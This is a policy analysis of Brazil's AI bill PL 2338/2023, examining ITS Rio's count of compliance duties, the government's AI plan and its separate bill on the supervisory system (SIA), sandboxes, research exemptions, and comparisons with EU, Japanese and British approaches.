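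In November 2024, ITS Rio found Brazilian parallels for only 13 of the 39 European duties, which is some evidence against the idea that Brazil copied the AI Act and added to it. Some of its matches are doubtful, however. For example, it paired the AI Act's right to an explanation with the Brazilian right to prior information, and left the Brazilian right to an explanation without a counterpart. The overlap may therefore be larger than ITS Rio's count, but ITS Rio dropped the comparison in 2025.

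### The government's AI plan

Three days after the 2025 count, ITS Rio applied it to the PBIA, the federal government's AI investment plan. Its *Análise da relação entre o Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (2025) classifies the plan's 37 immediate actions and finds that 20 would probably be high risk. Fourteen of these would face up to 59 duties, and the other six, which also use generative AI, up to 68. ITS Rio concludes that Congress and the government are working against each other, with the plan speeding up AI adoption and the bill slowing it down.

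ITS Rio describes its figures as ceilings because it adds together the duties of everyone involved in a system. Even counted that way, the ceiling is eight duties too high for 13 public projects. The study applies all 14 public-sector duties to every public project, but eight of them apply only to high-risk systems. ITS Rio's matrix marks seven of those eight "when high risk", and the other is a duty to adapt high-risk systems already in use. One project, which ITS Rio calls minimal risk, would use generative AI to serve Brazilians abroad. The study gives it 37 duties, but the correct ceiling is 29: 14 for any use, 9 for generative AI and 6 for the public sector. Three other generative AI projects also fall from 37 to 29, and nine projects without generative AI fall from 28 to 20.

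The spoken medical record, a project for the public health service (SUS), shows how much the number of duties depends on the risk category. The Ministry of Health would spend about R$2.5 million on generative AI that transcribes remote consultations. ITS Rio assigns the project all 68 duties because the system could count as aiding diagnoses and medical procedures. If the ministry bought the system from a company and only deployed it, the ministry itself would have at most 43 duties. If the system were not high risk, the ministry would have at most 14.

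The right category is unclear. Under the plan, the records are meant to make diagnoses faster and more accurate, which supports ITS Rio's reading, and a wrong transcription could mislead a doctor. But the high-risk entry applies only where there is a significant risk to patients, and Gomes's November draft exempted tools that perform a narrow procedural task. ITS Rio acknowledges that nobody can know the classifications in advance and says it chose the more conservative reading.

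ITS Rio did not apply the high-risk label consistently. In its table, a system for checking the quality of food bought for school meals is high risk, but "Retina sem AnomalIAs", a health project whose name suggests a tool for examining eyes, is not. ITS Rio doesn't explain either decision, so its figure of 20 high-risk actions is best read as a rough estimate.

Of the 37 actions, 33 are for public bodies, which would have duties that private users of similar systems would not. Some of these duties add little. For example, the duty to provide explanations and human review in high-risk cases largely repeats article 6. Others go further, such as the duty to stop using a system if its risks cannot be eliminated or mitigated. One reason to ask more of the state is that people who depend on a public service often cannot choose another provider.

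ITS Rio also says that the PBIA's budget leaves out the cost of complying with the bill, but it does not estimate that cost, which would matter most for small projects. A system to identify students at risk of dropping out has a budget of R$500,000 a year and, by ITS Rio's count, would have up to 59 duties. A data service for farmers has a budget of R$85 million and, after the correction, would have at most 29.

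## Who would supervise AI, and what ITS Rio proposes instead

Under the Senate text, existing agencies would supervise AI in their own sectors. The data protection authority (ANPD) would coordinate them and cover activities that have no regulator. ITS Rio also wants sector regulators to lead, but would have them grade risks. It would also base the law on competition and innovation as well as risk.

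### The SIA in the Senate text

The SIA brings together the ANPD, the sector authorities and two advisory bodies. Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, through which government, business, academics and civil society set guidelines for the internet, describes the advisory bodies in a technical note (CGI.br, 2026). One is a council on regulatory cooperation, with representatives of civil society, industry and people affected by AI. The other consists of experts and scientists.

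Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) also lists self-regulation bodies among the members. But Gomes rejected an amendment to add three representatives of business confederations, arguing that the SIA coordinates public bodies and is not meant to represent different sectors. The two descriptions are compatible if outsiders can advise but the public authorities decide.

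The ANPD writes general rules and acts as the "residual regulator". In economic activities without a regulator of their own, it can make rules, inspect companies and punish them. In December 2024, Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus tried to delete this role, arguing that the draft provided for it twice and concentrated too much power in one authority. Gomes accepted their amendments only in part, answering that the ANPD's powers filled a gap and so did not overlap with those of other agencies. Without a residual regulator, a company in an unregulated activity could have duties under the bill that no authority enforces.

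Article 50 allows fines of up to R$50 million per infringement, capped for private companies at 2% of their group's revenue in Brazil, and lets the authorities suspend a system. Gomes rejected an amendment that would, among other things, have stopped penalties from accumulating for the same conduct. He also added article 78, which requires the SIA to study periodically whether Congress should update the law.

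### PL 6.237/2025, the government's bill on the SIA

A senator introduced PL 2338/2023, but Brazil's Constitution reserves bills that create or reorganise federal bodies for the president. A court could therefore strike down the provisions on the SIA even if the rest of the law stood. According to CGI.br, the government sent Congress a separate bill, PL 6.237/2025, on 8 December 2025 to avoid this problem. *Indicação nº 121/2025* (Marques Junior, 2025) reprints that bill in full.

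| Function | Senate text of PL 2338/2023 | PL 6.237/2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the system | ANPD, as coordinator | A new council, the CBIA, made up of the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD |
| General rules | ANPD | ANPD, within the CBIA's guidelines |
| Activities with no regulator | ANPD | ANPD |
| Regulated sectors | Existing sector authorities | Existing sector authorities, which the government would designate |
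| Outside advice | Cooperation council and expert committee | Committee on regulation and innovation, and expert committee |

The main change would place ministers above the regulator. The CBIA would have to consult the other members before approving guidelines, but would not have to follow their advice. It could also order a review of the high-risk list, but the sector authority, or the ANPD where there is none, would still decide whether to add a use. The ANPD's loss of independence would depend on how detailed the CBIA's guidelines became.

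The government's bill has seven criteria for adding new high-risk uses, while Gomes's draft of November 2024 had eleven. The bill omits information integrity, which Gomes later removed from his own text. It also omits the difficulty of inspecting and controlling a system, although that is a reason for closer supervision. Before adding a use, regulators would have to analyse the rule's impact, hear those affected and plan a transition period. They could also decide when to relax or waive duties.

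The government's bill, PL 6.237/2025, cannot replace the AI bill. It gives regulators the power to punish but lists no penalties, and it refers to "new" high-risk uses without an initial list. Several articles mention duties and principles "in this law" that appear only in PL 2338/2023. If Congress passed the government's bill alone, supervisors would have very little to enforce.

Data Privacy Brasil found that the Chamber's 2025 hearings did not settle whether to create a new regulator or strengthen the ANPD and Anatel, the telecommunications agency. The government chose the ANPD, which has since become a full regulatory agency, but placed the new council over it. In March 2026, CGI.br still referred to PL 6.237/2025 as a separate proposal before Congress.

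### ITS Rio's plan for a different law

In its May 2024 note on the draft Gomes's office had released that April, ITS Rio proposed reorganising the whole bill into three parts covering competition, risk control and innovation. It argued that the draft did not address competition, barely addressed jobs, and left the promotion of AI to the executive.

On competition, ITS Rio relied on the British competition authority's analysis of foundation models, the large general models on which companies build other products. The authority warned that companies that control essential inputs may withhold them from rivals, that large companies may use their position to distort the choice of models, and that partnerships between the leading companies may strengthen the power they already have. ITS Rio wanted faster procedures for competition agencies and software to monitor AI markets continuously. It considered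 the EU's rules for "gatekeeper" platforms a useful but insufficient model, because power in the AI supply chain does not come only from controlling access to content.

ITS Rio offered to help write these provisions but did not include a draft, so it is hard to say exactly what Congress would have had to adopt. The government's bill of 2025 contains something similar. Under article 11, AI regulators must immediately tell Cade, Brazil's competition authority, about anything relevant to competition law. When investigating concrete signs of an offence, Cade could order developers of high-risk systems to open their training and test data. That would help with an investigation, but it falls well short of the continuous monitoring ITS Rio had in mind.

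ITS Rio also wanted the law to deal with school curricula and retraining, using Brazil's existing training and research institutions. The committee's December text includes a guideline on continuous training for workers, which Gomes traced to an amendment by Senator Fabiano Contarato.

ITS Rio's case for promoting innovation depends partly on cost. It says the EU's impact assessment estimated that high-risk uses consume 4–5% of the available investment, and argues that large companies can spread this cost while successful start-ups will have to sell themselves to these companies. A cost of 5% for everyone would give large companies no advantage, so the argument holds only if much of the cost is the same whatever the company's size. That is plausible for legal advice and documentation, but ITS Rio gives no figures by company size. Coalizão Direitos na Rede also fears acquisitions, but treats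 them as a reason not to exempt small firms.

The Senate text partly meets ITS Rio's call for regular sector reviews of risk. It lets regulators add high-risk uses, and article 78 provides for periodic studies. But those studies cover the law as a whole, and the risk categories remain in the statute.

### Sandboxes, research and consultation

ITS Rio made its most precise proposals on regulatory sandboxes. Article 46 of the April 2024 draft said that authorities "may" authorise them at a company's request. ITS Rio proposed requiring authorities to promote sandboxes, on their own initiative or on request, and requiring the competent authority to guarantee the money and staff for at least one. It took the model from the EU AI Act, which requires each member state to have at least one sandbox.

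ITS Rio also proposed priority access to sandboxes for small and medium-sized firms and start-ups that meet the entry conditions. The OECD had warned that sandboxes are selective because authorities have limited time and money. Priority access helps the small firms that get in, but a sandbox with room for ten companies would do little for the rest, so ITS Rio's budget requirement matters as much as its priority rule.

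The later texts partly meet these proposals. CGI.br credits the Senate text with encouraging test environments for companies of different sizes, and points to several other forms of relief. Article 67 requires different criteria for small firms and start-ups that help develop Brazil's technology industry, and article 7 allows them simpler procedures for explaining decisions. The government's bill goes further on access. Its article 8 requires sector authorities and the ANPD to promote sandboxes and to give small firms, start-ups and research institutions priority in them, but it sets no minimum number and provides no budget.

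The proposal on scientific research was less successful. The April draft exempted research, testing and development as long as the results did not go on the market. ITS Rio objected that a scientific system would lose its exemption as soon as a university put it into circulation, whereas the AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. ITS Rio proposed exempting research that reaches the market if its purpose remains solely scientific.

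The comparison with Europe leaves out half of the European rule. The AI Act exempts purely scientific systems and, separately, research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. The April draft resembled the second exemption, and ITS Rio's wording would have replaced it with the first instead of adding to it. Read literally, that wording would have removed the exemption for a company testing a commercial product before launch, because the testing's purpose is not exclusively scientific. ITS Rio surely didn't intend this, since it wanted to widen the exemption.

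Mecias de Jesus later proposed exempting AI developed specifically for scientific research, unless it was high risk. Gomes rejected the amendment in December 2024, saying the existing exemption was already broad. Article 73 of the Senate text instead provides for simplified rules for some research projects. Researchers whose systems qualify would have lighter duties but would still come under the law.

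ITS Rio also asked for a calendar of consultations using different methods, including online tools for public participation. It wanted legislators to reply formally, explaining which contributions they had accepted and why, as Brazil's central bank does in its own consultations. The Senate responded with more hearings. After three in early July 2024, Gomes put the total at 12 and called the debate one of the Senate's most open in recent years. Ronaldo Lemos spoke at a further hearing that September. Gomes's reports explain his decisions on senators' amendments, but they are not replies to the public.

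The Chamber heard a wide range of people. Data Privacy Brasil found that, from the second hearing on, 33.1% of speakers came from the private sector, 27.7% from government, 21.6% from civil society and 15% from the technical and scientific community. This range addresses ITS Rio's complaint about diversity better than its complaint about method, because only people the committee invited could speak. CGI.br, which supports the bill, asked the Chamber to leave enough time between the rapporteur's new text and the floor vote for people to read the text and respond.

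### What ITS Rio takes from other countries

In its comparative report, ITS Rio presented Japan and the United Kingdom as alternatives to the European model. A Japanese government council, chaired by the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo, recommended in May 2023 that the country first apply existing laws to AI, add flexible sector rules only where those laws fell short, and avoid a general AI law. As an example of this approach, ITS Rio cited a reform of Japan's traffic law that took effect in April 2023 and allowed fully autonomous vehicles on public roads under certain conditions, without any general law on AI.

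The British government's 2023 policy paper set out five principles, including safety and transparency, for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. The minister responsible, Michelle Donelan, said the government did not intend to legislate at first, because doing so too early could burden companies.

Since then, Japan's parliament has passed a law specifically on AI. The May 2025 law promotes research and use and has no penalties for companies, so it differs greatly from the AI Act, but Japan is no longer an example of a country without an AI law. In the United Kingdom, the government elected in July 2024 announced plans for binding requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, while leaving most other uses to existing regulators. These changes support ITS Rio's view that countries can combine regulatory models. They also suggest that governments starting with existing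 law may later find it insufficient.

ITS Rio's *Árvore Regulatória na União Europeia*, from September 2024, also argues that a country that copies the EU's AI Act without the laws connected to it will get an incomplete and ineffective version. It compares European digital law to a tree whose branches depend on one another, and describes eleven of these connected laws, on data, product safety, cybersecurity, and digital services and markets. For example, European rules on public data give AI developers training material, and the Digital Services Act already makes very large platforms assess and reduce their risks.

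Some of these connections are looser than the report suggests. It cites "article 118" of the AI Act for the link with the platform rules, although it says elsewhere that the act has 113 articles. The passage is actually in recital 118, part of the act's explanatory introduction. Another of the connections was to a proposed directive on liability for AI, which the European Commission said in February 2025 it would withdraw.

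The larger weakness is that ITS Rio surveys the European laws but does not compare them with Brazil's. Brazil has the LGPD, which the report says was inspired by Europe's data protection law, and a consumer code that applies to AI products. The gaps in Brazil's supporting laws are therefore more likely to be in areas such as data sharing. The argument is also in tension with ITS Rio's complaint, repeated in the same report, that the bill has more duties than the AI Act. If Brazil lacks laws that Europe has, an AI bill may need some extra duties to cover what those laws cover in Europe.

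The EU's timetable is better evidence for ITS Rio's position. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. A Brazilian law with similar duties would also need standards and guidance, which the ANPD and sector agencies would have to produce or adopt.

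### The case for a central coordinator

The strongest institutional support for the Senate's design comes from CGI.br. Its *Nota pública sobre PL 2.338/2023 e regulação de sistemas de IA*, issued in November 2025, welcomed the ANPD's role as consistent with the agency's work on data protection and children's safety online. In March 2026, CGI.br added a detailed defence of the bill, arguing that duties increase with risk and that ordinary AI uses have few duties beyond what other laws already require. (ITS Rio's count of 14 duties for any use includes the copyright duties.) CGI.br has an interest in the outcome, since it has asked for a seat on one of the system's advisory bodies.

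The clearest gap CGI.br cites in existing law is facial recognition by the police. A monitoring project counted 495 active public security projects in December 2025, with about 87 million people potentially under surveillance. The LGPD leaves public security to a separate law, which Congress has not passed. The AI bill would fill this gap only in part, because of its exceptions for the police. CGI.br would delete those exceptions but let regulators create new ones under a specific law, after a public consultation.

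CGI.br disagrees more directly with ITS Rio on credit scoring. It wants to add credit scoring to the high-risk list, while ITS Rio uses it as an example of AI that banking rules already cover. CGI.br cites a 2017 publication by the consumer institute Idec on a classification by the credit bureau Serasa, whose categories included "undisciplined consumers" and people "ageing on the outskirts". It argues that without the high-risk label, people could not demand an explanation or show that such a generalisation does not apply to them. This overstates the gap, because Article 20 of the LGPD already lets people request a review of fully automated decisions about their credit profile and information on the criteria. The bill's high-risk rules would add human oversight and an impact assessment before the system goes into use.

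In January 2026, Idec asked the government to suspend Grok, the AI assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, for violating the rights of women, children and adolescents. Grok had produced sexualised images of people without their consent. CGI.br cites the case in its argument about generative AI, pointing out that the bill's ban depends on a system's purpose and that it would be hard to show xAI built Grok to produce such images. It proposes that regulators be able to ban a system if its developer repeatedly fails to prevent prohibited uses. A chatbot like Grok belongs to no particular sector, so sector-based regulators would first have to settle which of them was responsible.

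A central law would still leave gaps, such as AI that moderates online content, which Article 77 of the Senate text leaves to separate legislation. CGI.br wants the article deleted so that regulators can act.

ITS Rio acknowledges that decentralised rules can become inconsistent, and can quickly lose their relevance if sectors do not update them. In its May 2024 note, it proposes that regulators review their rules regularly to keep them relevant, but it names no authority to settle conflicts between agencies or to supervise uses that cut across sectors, such as recruitment software. The Senate text gives both tasks to the SIA, which the ANPD coordinates. ITS Rio could accept that arrangement and still argue for moving the risk categories out of the statute, because the ANPD could do this work whether regulators or Congress set the categories.
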